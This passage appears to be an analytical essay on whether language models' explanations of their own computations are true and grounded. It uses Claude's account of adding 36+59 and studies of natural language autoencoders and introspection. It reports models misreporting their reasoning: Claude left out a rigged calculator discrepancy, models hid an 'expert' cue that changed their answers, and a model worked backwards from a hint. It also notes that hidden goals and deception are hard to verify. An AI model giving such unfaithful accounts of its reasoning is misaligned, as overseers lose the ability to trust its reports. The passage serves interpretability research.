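The first row gives the average similarity to the label, scored out of 100 by a language model. The other two rows give the percentage of answers that matched the key exactly. In the first row, Llama 3.1 8B was the target and Qwen3-8B was the "other model". In the other two rows, these roles were swapped.

Without training, the models were very bad at this. Untrained Qwen said that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, when it actually did in roughly half. Training helped a great deal, and the explainers could answer questions they had not seen before.

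Li and colleagues treat the trained copy's advantage as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model could. On the first question, though, the slightly older Llama 3 8B explained Llama 3.1 8B as well as the copy did, so having similar internals seems to matter more than being the same model.

The three answer keys concern different things. A label for a direction describes what the direction responds to, but that may have no influence on the answer. The replacement test measures what a part of the network does. The hint test shows only that the hint made a difference, because it doesn't look inside the network.

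An explainer can't learn more about the mechanism than its answer key contains. A copy of Claude trained to predict how removing the 6 from 36+59 would change its answer could learn to do this perfectly without any information about carrying, because every correct method uses the 6. An answer key made from swaps across the carry boundary would be more useful, because the carry model and the parallel model predict different answers for those swaps.

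The explainer also learns any mistakes in the answer key. If the key came from attribution graphs, Claude would learn to report a rough estimate and a last digit, along with any steps that the transcoder introduced but Claude doesn't perform. If the key came from the flexible maps that seemed to find a carry in Llama, a model could learn to report a carry that it doesn't use, and the report would be scored as correct.

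The explainer does not repeat every mistake in the official labels. Li and colleagues also scored descriptions by how well a separate model could use them to predict when a direction would be active. The explainer's descriptions scored 45.1, higher than the official labels' 43.3, because some of the labels were poor. A judge who compares the explainer's descriptions with the labels will mark it down when it improves on a bad one, so a low score from the judge can mean that the label was wrong.

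### Scoring a description by rebuilding the activity

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) turns a model's internal activity at one layer and one token into English, then tries to recover the activity from the English alone. This doesn't require anyone to write an answer key. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for three Claude models, including the one that added 36 and 59.

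It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives the activity, a list of numbers h, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only those paragraphs and produces a list of numbers ĥ.

Training rewards the verbalizer for text that brings ĥ close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of that text. The score is the *fraction of variance explained*:

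FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activity over many texts. Someone who ignored the description and always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The Claude NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require the text to be readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first trained both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. During the main training, they also used a penalty that kept the verbalizer's writing fairly close to the style of those summaries.

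In one example, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool that they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for "ends in 91", which was active when Claude read the problem, had more influence on the final answer than a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

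If Claude had said "I worked it out myself and ignored the tool", this would be fairly good evidence that it was telling the truth, but not evidence about how it got 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs can't currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model implements. An NLA reads one layer at a time, whereas "I carried the 1" describes a sequence of steps.

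NLA outputs can also include invented details, such as a particular king when the text is only about the dynasty. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens and treating them as hypotheses to test by other methods.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

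Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction score would not show that an explanation is true. The reconstructor can rebuild an internal state using only enough information to identify it, without any information about what the state does.

Their example is a description in two parts. The first lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The list may be enough to identify the state. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. Changing the second part could alter the reconstruction somewhat, but the score would depend on how closely the reconstruction matched the original activity, and the truth of the claim would matter only if it affected that match.

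The same thing could happen with addition. An NLA might describe some activity in Llama as "the ones digits add up to more than 10, so the model is carrying the 1". The first half could be right, since classifiers can read this information from Llama's activity, and it could be enough for the reconstructor to reproduce that activity. The whole description would then score well, even if the model never carries the 1.

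Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the score depends on truth by deleting individual claims from the descriptions. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But all these claims were about the text the model was reading, so the test doesn't cover claims about what a state does. False claims related to the text also helped the reconstructor more than unrelated false claims did. Šekrst and Geld point out that we should expect this if the score rewards closeness.

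A later experiment supports them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from ordinary summaries by Claude, and the other from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. After training, the first had an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although Claude judged 99.3% of the second NLA's claims wrong.

The likely reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. So a small amount of true information was probably enough to identify most of the state, almost regardless of what the rest of the description said.

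Few of the ordinary NLA's claims were correct either. In the Qwen experiment, the share of correct claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training, although Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, says that explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved. The Qwen experiment used a small model and little training data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64% of its claims about themes correct. Yet the Opus NLA's FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of the Qwen NLA after its main training.

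Someone defending NLAs could reply that the descriptions NLAs produce affect what models do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description written while Claude was planning a rhyme, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activity. Adding the difference to Claude's activity made Claude drop the "rabbit" rhyme, and it often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. In another test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of a prompt that offered a reward for even numbers, and Claude gave more odd numbers.

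Šekrst and Geld answer that the new word makes the reconstructor produce a different state, and that the evidence for what the state does comes from watching Claude's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. This seems right, but it is an objection to the score, not to NLAs in general. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest editing a claim about what a state does and then testing the edit on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their main examples by other methods.

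The two sides differ more over cases where no other method is available. Šekrst and Geld worry most about hidden goals and deception, because nobody can observe these directly in a real model, so it may be impossible to check the description another way. A description of addition is easier to check. If an NLA described a carry in Claude, researchers could work out what should happen to 36+59 without the carry, then remove it and test that prediction.

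### Does the explanation use what caused the answer?

Even a true explanation may have no connection to the process it describes. A *grounded* report is both true of that process and caused by it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested for grounding by giving models a reason for their answers that the experimenter already knew.

The models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions, both with and without a sentence saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. The sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, two of the three mentioned the expert in less than 2% of cases, and the third in 6.4%.

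Experimenters plant a cue and run the same model with and without it to see whether the cue changes the answer. They then check the model's report against that result. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember the first attempt. The comparison shows that the cue changed the answer, but not by what internal steps.

The models' explanations left out the cue, so they were clearly incomplete. But the cue could still have influenced what the models wrote, much as a person's mood can influence an excuse that doesn't mention it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for this influence inside the models and compared each result with a control unrelated to which option the cue named.

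One test copied internal activity from the moment of answering into the later calculation that begins the explanation. This moved the model's predictions by 0.194 on the study's scale, but activity from a run in which the expert had picked a different option moved them by 0.189. The first result therefore does not show that the explanation uses the earlier state, because the model was reacting to having outside activity put into it, whatever that activity represented.

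In another test, Eftekharizadeh looked for directions that represent the option named by the cue. In Llama 3.2 3B, such directions predicted the cue's effect on new questions almost perfectly. Removing the relevant direction shifted the start of the explanation, but only 0.28% as much as changing the cue itself. Eftekharizadeh then fitted directions the same way after scrambling the labels for which option the cue had named. These meaningless directions produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. A random direction with a similar shape had a much smaller effect, so a researcher who used only that control would have accepted the result.

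Something similar happened with the supposed carry in Llama, where maps trained in the same way could also make the carry change the answer by 3. In both cases, the method could produce an apparently good result without the variable it was supposed to test.

A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, did pass one test, but the intervention changed its activity about three times as much as one control did and twelve times as much as the other, so the larger effect may only reflect a larger change. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the explanation's use of the cue is "not established". The cue could still influence the explanation by a route that none of the tests covered.

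An experimenter could test Claude's account in much the same way, by leaving "95" in the conversation, changing the internal activity that had produced it, and seeing whether the explanation changed. Attention would let Claude read that earlier activity while it wrote the explanation. If Claude kept describing the school method whatever the experimenter changed, its account would probably come from the visible numbers and from what people usually say about addition.

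### True by luck

A report can also match the answer key without being grounded, when it is right for the wrong reason. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) calls a report *faithful* if it matches what the model does, and reserves "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded.

Researchers trained models to make choices for fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, might have to choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. The researchers gave each character random preferences, so a model couldn't guess them from common sense, and showed the model only the correct choices. Later, in a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each of the five attributes.

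They checked the model's reports against the set of weights that best fitted its own choices. These weights describe behaviour at a fairly high level. Two networks that made the same choices through entirely different circuits would have the same fitted weights, so a model could report them perfectly without revealing anything about how it compares two washing machines.

After 1,000 training steps, the preferences shown in Qwen3-32B's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports of those preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with the preferences themselves. By step 3,000 the correlations had risen to 0.92 for its choices and 0.83 for its reports, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

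To find out whether the accurate reports were grounded, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences and made good choices, but only one reported those preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. They then scored how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical.

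The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that, on the whole, the accurate models' choices and reports drew on the same stored preferences.

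The test doesn't work well for a single model because the two groups overlap, with some accurate models having low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that one of these might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports through a process unconnected with its choices. Comparing its reports with the answer key would not reveal this, because the reports are true.

Anthropic could easily train Claude to answer every question about its addition by saying that it estimates the total and finds the last digit separately. If the attribution graph is right, this would be a true account of how Claude adds 36+59. But Claude would keep giving the same answer even if later training taught it to carry. An adult who says "I remembered it" after every small sum is likewise right whenever memory did supply the answer.

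The similarity test would also need changes before anyone used it on Claude. In the study, choosing and reporting took place in separate conversations, so a report and a choice could share a source, but the report couldn't come from the choice. Claude's account was about one particular calculation, and a shared source of arithmetical knowledge wouldn't connect the account to that calculation. Claude also had to add 6 and 9 again to write "6+9=15" in its explanation, so the same addition features could be active in both the calculation and the explanation even if the explanation made no use of how Claude had reached 95.

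## When is an account wrong, and when is it only coarse or incomplete?

Someone who asks "Briefly, how did you get that?" could be asking for a report of what produced the 95, a justification that shows 95 is right, or a method they could use themselves. Claude's reply about carrying the 1 can be a good answer to one of these requests and a false answer to another.

### What did the question ask for?

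There are good reasons to read Claude's account as a justification of its answer. People who ask a chatbot for a sum mostly want to know whether they can trust the answer, and they can check Claude's steps without knowing anything about its internals. Teachers often ask pupils how they got an answer for the same reason. On this reading the account is sound, because the steps prove that 36+59 is 95 regardless of who writes them down.

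Claude may also have been offering a method for adding. The school method works for numbers of any length, and anyone with a pencil can follow it. Advice to estimate the total to within 5 and find the last digit separately would be less useful, because most people can't reliably estimate that closely without more or less doing the sum. So the carrying account probably teaches addition better than a true description of the parallel-pathway mechanism would.

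The wording favours reading Claude's answer as a causal report, though. "How did you get that?" refers to something Claude had already done, and Claude replied in the first person and the past tense, with a "then" between the steps. A justification needs none of these features. Suppose a pupil copies 95 from a neighbour and then gives the teacher Claude's explanation word for word. The arithmetic is correct and the pupil clearly understands addition, but "I carried the 1" is untrue.

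*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes *causal-mechanistic* explanations, which describe a process step by step from cause to effect, from *nomological* ones, which appeal to general laws. "It's 95 because of the rules of addition" is nomological. It is equally true of a child, a cash register and Claude, so we can't learn from it how any of them got the answer. Claude's account can be false only if we read it as causal, so that is the reading to test.

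### A test in four steps

1. Work out what the account asserts: which intermediate values, in what order, and which of them depend on which.
2. Look for those values in the network, using a mapping chosen for reasons other than making the account come out true.
3. Check what the account predicts about interventions and errors.
4. See whether the evidence against the account still holds without the replacement model.

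The first step comes first because someone who has already looked inside the network may be tempted to reinterpret the account to fit.

Dependencies between steps are easy to overlook. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine of 0.8 led to 4. Tracing its internals indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing the 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Someone who checked only for intermediate values would have found the 0.8 and accepted the account, even though it reversed the dependency.

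Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a strict standard for the second step. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it describes at each layer closely match the model's own. The carrying account is behaviourally faithful on two-digit sums, since both the school method and Claude always get them right.

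The second standard is too strict for an ordinary remark if we apply it literally. Claude's account has three steps and doesn't mention layers, so most layers would match nothing in it even if Claude had carried. Causal abstraction only requires every value the account names to have a counterpart with the right causes and effects, and the account can leave other things out. Barez and colleagues define faithfulness the same way, and accept that a faithful explanation need not describe every internal computation.

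The third step follows from Geiger and colleagues' view that a causal explanation should answer "what-if-things-were-different" questions, such as what Claude would have answered if the carry had been 0. Errors can also help test an account, since someone who only estimates should make mistakes close to the right answer. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) notes that language models' errors are often spread across the digits of an answer instead of clustering around its value. This pattern is evidence against "I estimated it" as a full account of those models, but not against an account that combines an estimate with a separate last digit. Claude made no errors on two-digit sums, so in its case this step depends on interventions.

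### Five verdicts

For a more familiar example, suppose someone who has just arrived says, "I came by train, then walked."

| Verdict | When it applies | What the traveller did |
|---|---|---|
| True but coarse | Every step happened, and the missing detail is inside those steps | Changed trains twice |
| Incomplete | Every step happened, but so did something else that mattered | Also took a ferry |
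| Partly true | The step that sets this method apart happened, but another step is wrong | Took the train, then a taxi |
| False | The step that sets this method apart did not happen | Drove all the way |
| Undetermined | The evidence doesn't favour either side | Nobody knows |

Coarse accounts are common in computing. Geiger and colleagues mention stochastic gradient descent, a general procedure for training networks. Adam is a version of it with a particular rule for updating the network, and a program that uses Adam must also specify details such as the size of the updates. The statement "We trained it by gradient descent" is true of such a program, but it omits the update rule and these other details.

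The line between coarse and incomplete is less sharp. One way to draw it is to call an account incomplete if its omissions would mislead someone about what would have happened under different conditions. An account that leaves out the traveller's changes of train is only coarse, because a listener still knows that a rail strike would have stopped the journey. Leaving out the ferry makes the account incomplete, since the listener will wrongly think that a storm at sea would have made no difference.

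### Three clauses

**"6+9=15"** is half right. The lookup for 6 and 9 is a reasonable counterpart to "I added the ones", but it leads to "the sum ends in 5", not to 15. The 15 is present in the sense that an experimenter who saw the lookup active could work it out, but the experiments don't show Claude using the ten. "I looked up 6 and 9 and got an answer ending in 5" would have been a better report.

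The clause "carried the 1" distinguishes the school method from other ways of adding. It means that some value was 1 because the ones had reached 10, and that the tens digit depended on that value. The attribution graph has no such value, and suppressing the lookup for 6 and 9 in Claude itself didn't push the answer towards 85. Studies of other models' neurons, which used no replacement model, also found addition without a carry.

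"Probably false" seems the right verdict. Most of the available evidence is against the account, so "undetermined" would be too weak, but the published experiments on Claude still don't cover swaps across the carry boundary or any carry that works through attention.

Better evidence for a carry comes from a different group of language models. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma-7B, which read and write numbers one digit at a time. Just before these models write a digit, a few attention heads in the middle layers bring in information from the column to its right. In sums with a single carry, such as 44+28, the researchers stopped the two most important heads from reading that column.

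| Model | Normal accuracy | Two carry heads blocked | Random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 96.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 88.9% |

With the carry heads blocked, the models still added the two digits in the column but left out the extra 1, so their answer to 44+28 would begin with 6 instead of 7. The ones digits must affect the tens somehow, and this result shows that the extra 1 reaches the tens by its own route, which an experimenter can cut without disturbing the rest of the addition.

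If Gemma-7B explained 44+28 by repeating Claude's explanation with the numbers changed, the account would be partly true. Gemma carries, but it writes the tens digit before the ones digit, so "then added the tens" has the order wrong. Even this carry works mainly between neighbouring columns. In Mistral, replacing the activity for one digit could change the probability of the predicted answer by up to 50 percentage points when the carry came from the neighbouring column, but by only about 2 when it came from one column further away.

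Wang and colleagues' result doesn't transfer easily to Claude, which has no separate ones column for an attention head to attend to. But their method doesn't require a replacement model, and it targets attention, which the experiments on Claude didn't cover.

**"3+5+1=9"** also partly matches Claude's computation. Some of Claude's features respond to sums that begin with a 9, so the 9 has a counterpart. The 3, 5 and 1 don't appear to have counterparts, because the size pathway works with each number as a whole, such as "near 36" and "near 60", not with the digits 3 and 5.

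Evidence from other models makes this less certain. *Modular Arithmetic* reports separate neuron groups for each digit, including in a model that reads 347 as a single token, so a model can receive a whole number and still calculate the tens separately. Levy and Geva also found that models represent each digit of a number on its own circle. Claude might have a tens calculation that the graph split across other features. That would make "3+5" accurate, but 3+5 is only 8. The clause also adds a carried 1, so it is still wrong if Claude didn't carry.

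On the causal reading, then, the account as a whole is probably false. The part about the 6 and the 9 is true, but it would also be true of almost any method that works out the last digit separately.

### Other accounts of the same sum

"I added them" is true but coarse. It is also the safest answer Claude could have given, because it includes no claim about intermediate steps.

"I estimated the total and worked out the last digit" is a riskier account, but it holds up well. For it to be true, the two results must be independent of each other and the answer must depend on both. The suppression experiments support that independence. The account omits the lookups and the medium-precision pathway, but both fit within its steps, so it is probably true but coarse. The missing swap across the carry boundary would also test it. If the estimate depended on a carry, the account would be incomplete.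 Even a true account of this kind may not be a grounded report.

"I worked out that it ended in 5" is probably true but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why Claude answered 95 instead of 85.

An account can also resemble the graph and still be false. Many people would add 36 and 59 by rounding 59 up to 60, getting 96 and taking off 1. If Claude said it added this way, its account would be false, because the graph contains no step that reaches exactly 96 and none that subtracts 1. The exact last digit comes from the other pathway. The account would still look closer to the mechanism than carrying does, because Claude has a lookup for "near 36 plus near 60".

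"I just knew it" would also be false if it meant that Claude had stored the answer to this particular sum, because the answer depended on features that Claude also uses for many other sums. But it would fairly describe how Claude gets from 6 and 9 to a final digit of 5.

### Six months after August

The same test works on hypothetical accounts. Suppose someone asked Llama 3.1 8B which month comes six months after August, and it answered "February". It might explain, "I counted forward six months", or "August is month 8, 8+6 is 14, and month 14 is February."

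Counting forward implies intermediate months, from September to January, each depending on the one before. Feucht and colleagues found a different pattern. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately, with more than 95% success. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that this layer had combined the two. Their swaps with ordinary sums showed that the result was a total, not a month.

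Llama's errors also suggest that it doesn't count through the months. Someone who counts should find "two months after December" very easy and make more mistakes as the count gets longer. Llama correctly answered 82% of questions about periods of up to 12 months, and most of its mistakes came when the answer passed the end of the year, even when the period was only two months. This would make sense if Llama adds first and then has trouble converting totals above 12.

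So "I counted forward six months" is false if it means that Llama went through the months one at a time. If it means only that Llama's answer was the month six months later, it is true but only restates the question.

The second account is true but coarse. It leaves out how Llama gets from 8 and 6 to 14, which Feucht and colleagues partly explained, and how it gets from 14 to February, which they didn't investigate. The evidence comes from the original model, although the researchers had to learn which directions to change. They learned some of these directions only from ordinary sums, and those still worked on months, which is one reason to trust the directions. With "four months after March", for example, changing the total from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and changes of this kind generally had the intended effect.

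A more detailed version of this account could easily be wrong. "I divided 14 by 12 and took the remainder" is correct arithmetic, but Feucht and colleagues found that Llama can't reliably solve such remainder problems when asked to do so explicitly. It may convert 14 to February in some other way, so the accuracy of that version is undetermined.

An account can also be true when the answer is wrong. When Llama got a month question wrong, the swaps still produced the right total 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", "I added 20 to 10 and got 30" could then be a true report of how Llama began, even though it then named the wrong month. Claude seems to have given a right answer but a false account for 36+59.

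### Is the carrying account "lossy, not false"?

The nearest thing to a published defence of Claude's account comes from Barez and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of models' explanations. Their subject is *chain-of-thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. They set four requirements for it to be a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance:** changing a step should affect the conclusion.
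- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion should really rest on the stated reasoning.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning should disclose every factor that was critical.
- **Soundness:** the steps should follow proper standards, such as those of logic.

They classify 36+59 as a "latent shortcut", in which a model reaches the right answer by a method it doesn't mention. In their table, this kind of failure violates only completeness, and they call the resulting explanation "lossy, not false".

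Claude's account would be incomplete rather than wrong if Claude had carried the 1 and also used lookups, but had mentioned only the carrying. Barez and colleagues describe Claude as using "addition calculation features" alongside its lookups, which may be why they see an omission. But the other features in the graph represent a number to be added or a property of the sum, and none is evidently a carry. If we added the lookups to Claude's account, it would still include a carry that probably never happened.

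Another entry in the same table seems to fit better. It covers models that follow a bias in the prompt and then give other reasons for their answer, and it describes their reasoning as asserting "a decision process that is not the operative one". Barez and colleagues call this "actively misleading", which sounds harsh when applied to Claude's account, since the sum was correct and nobody had tried to influence it. But an account can be false without being a lie or doing harm, and Claude may have had no access to the process it was describing.

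The first two requirements don't suit Claude's account. To test causal relevance, an experimenter changes a written step and sees whether the conclusion changes. Claude had already answered 95 before it wrote its explanation, so changing the explanation could not have affected the answer, and even a perfect description would fail the test.

If Claude had written its working first, the test would make sense. An experimenter could change "carry the 1" to "carry nothing" and see whether Claude then answered 85. If it did, "I carried the 1" would be a true account of the written calculation, even if no single forward pass contained a carry. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related distinction between a model, which predicts the next token, and the larger system around it, which may include written reasoning and tools. In the actual conversation, Claude wrote no working before the answer, so the larger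 system hadn't carried the 1 either.

### "Nobody was talking about circuits"

People who say "I carried the 1" know nothing about their neurons and don't mean to describe them, so it may seem unfair to check Claude's use of the phrase against its features and attention heads.

A claim can depend on facts the speaker knows nothing about. "I remembered your birthday" isn't about neurons, but it is false if the speaker's brain hadn't stored the date and a phone supplied it. Similarly, "I carried the 1" implies that there was a carry, but not what it was made of. The test therefore accepts any suitable part or direction in the network as a counterpart.

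In a more radical version of the objection, "carrying" refers to something people do on paper or in their heads, so it is neither true nor false of a single forward pass. This would keep the account from being false, but it has a serious drawback, because the account could not be true as a higher-level description either and would only be a justification or a lesson. The restriction also looks arbitrary, since people readily say that a cash register carries.

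It is also unclear whether Claude meant to report anything or was only writing the kind of explanation that usually follows such a question. In the second case, we might not want to call the reply an assertion by Claude, but a reader can still take it as information about how Claude adds, and that information is probably wrong.

### Is "false" too blunt?

Most of what Claude wrote was correct arithmetic, and one of the three clauses is half right. A single verdict on the whole account would hide this, so it is better to judge each clause separately.

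Counting correct clauses wouldn't be a good measure of truth, though. Claude could have raised its score by adding "I read the two numbers" and "I gave the answer in one word". The clauses also differ in importance. A mistake about the carry is serious because that step is supposed to decide between 85 and 95.

The objection is stronger when an account fits a network nearly all the time. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input, where it makes a mistake. A more complicated algorithm that included the mistake would match the network perfectly. Yet the simple algorithm may explain more, especially if something keeps correcting the network towards it. It is also the only one of the two that lets us say the network got that input wrong. On this view, an account can be a good explanation without being exactly true.

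This helps the account in which Llama adds 8 and 6, because the evidence fits it on many questions but not all. It helps little with the account in which Claude carries, where the doubt is whether the carry exists at all, not whether there are a few exceptions. Carrying also isn't an obvious ideal that Claude falls short of, since training would have rewarded any accurate method equally.

Yan describes a language model as appearing to process carries, calculate the sum and then determine each digit, much like Claude's account. This gives little reason to soften the verdict, because the description is based on what classifiers could read from the model's activity, which doesn't show that the answer depends on a carry.

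### Does it depend on who is asking?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a network depends on the listener's purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly may need less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They quote a maxim known as Dmitry's Koan: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." An extended version adds that we have to choose how to measure precision.

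Claude's account scores 100% if we measure precision by how often it predicts Claude's answers to two-digit sums. It seems to do much worse if we measure how well it predicts what happens when someone changes Claude's internal state. A defender could therefore say that the account is accurate enough for ordinary users, who will never change that state.

The first measure is the right one for checking a bill. But it gives the same perfect score to every correct method of addition, including methods that contradict each other, so it can't be the right measure for determining which method Claude used. A user who only cares about the total is asking for a justification, and Claude's account is a good one.

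A low demand for precision is also a reason to give a vaguer account, not a specific one that is wrong. A tourist map can leave out most of a city's streets, but it shouldn't show a bridge that doesn't exist. For listeners who want little detail, "I added them" is enough. "I carried the 1" adds detail that they don't need and that is probably false.

In closer cases, whether an account is good enough can still depend on what it is for. The swaps from month questions into ordinary sums worked in just over 60% of cases. That is probably enough for someone who wants to know roughly how Llama handles months, especially since other experiments support the same account, but not for someone who needs to know how it reached one particular answer, which could be among the exceptions.
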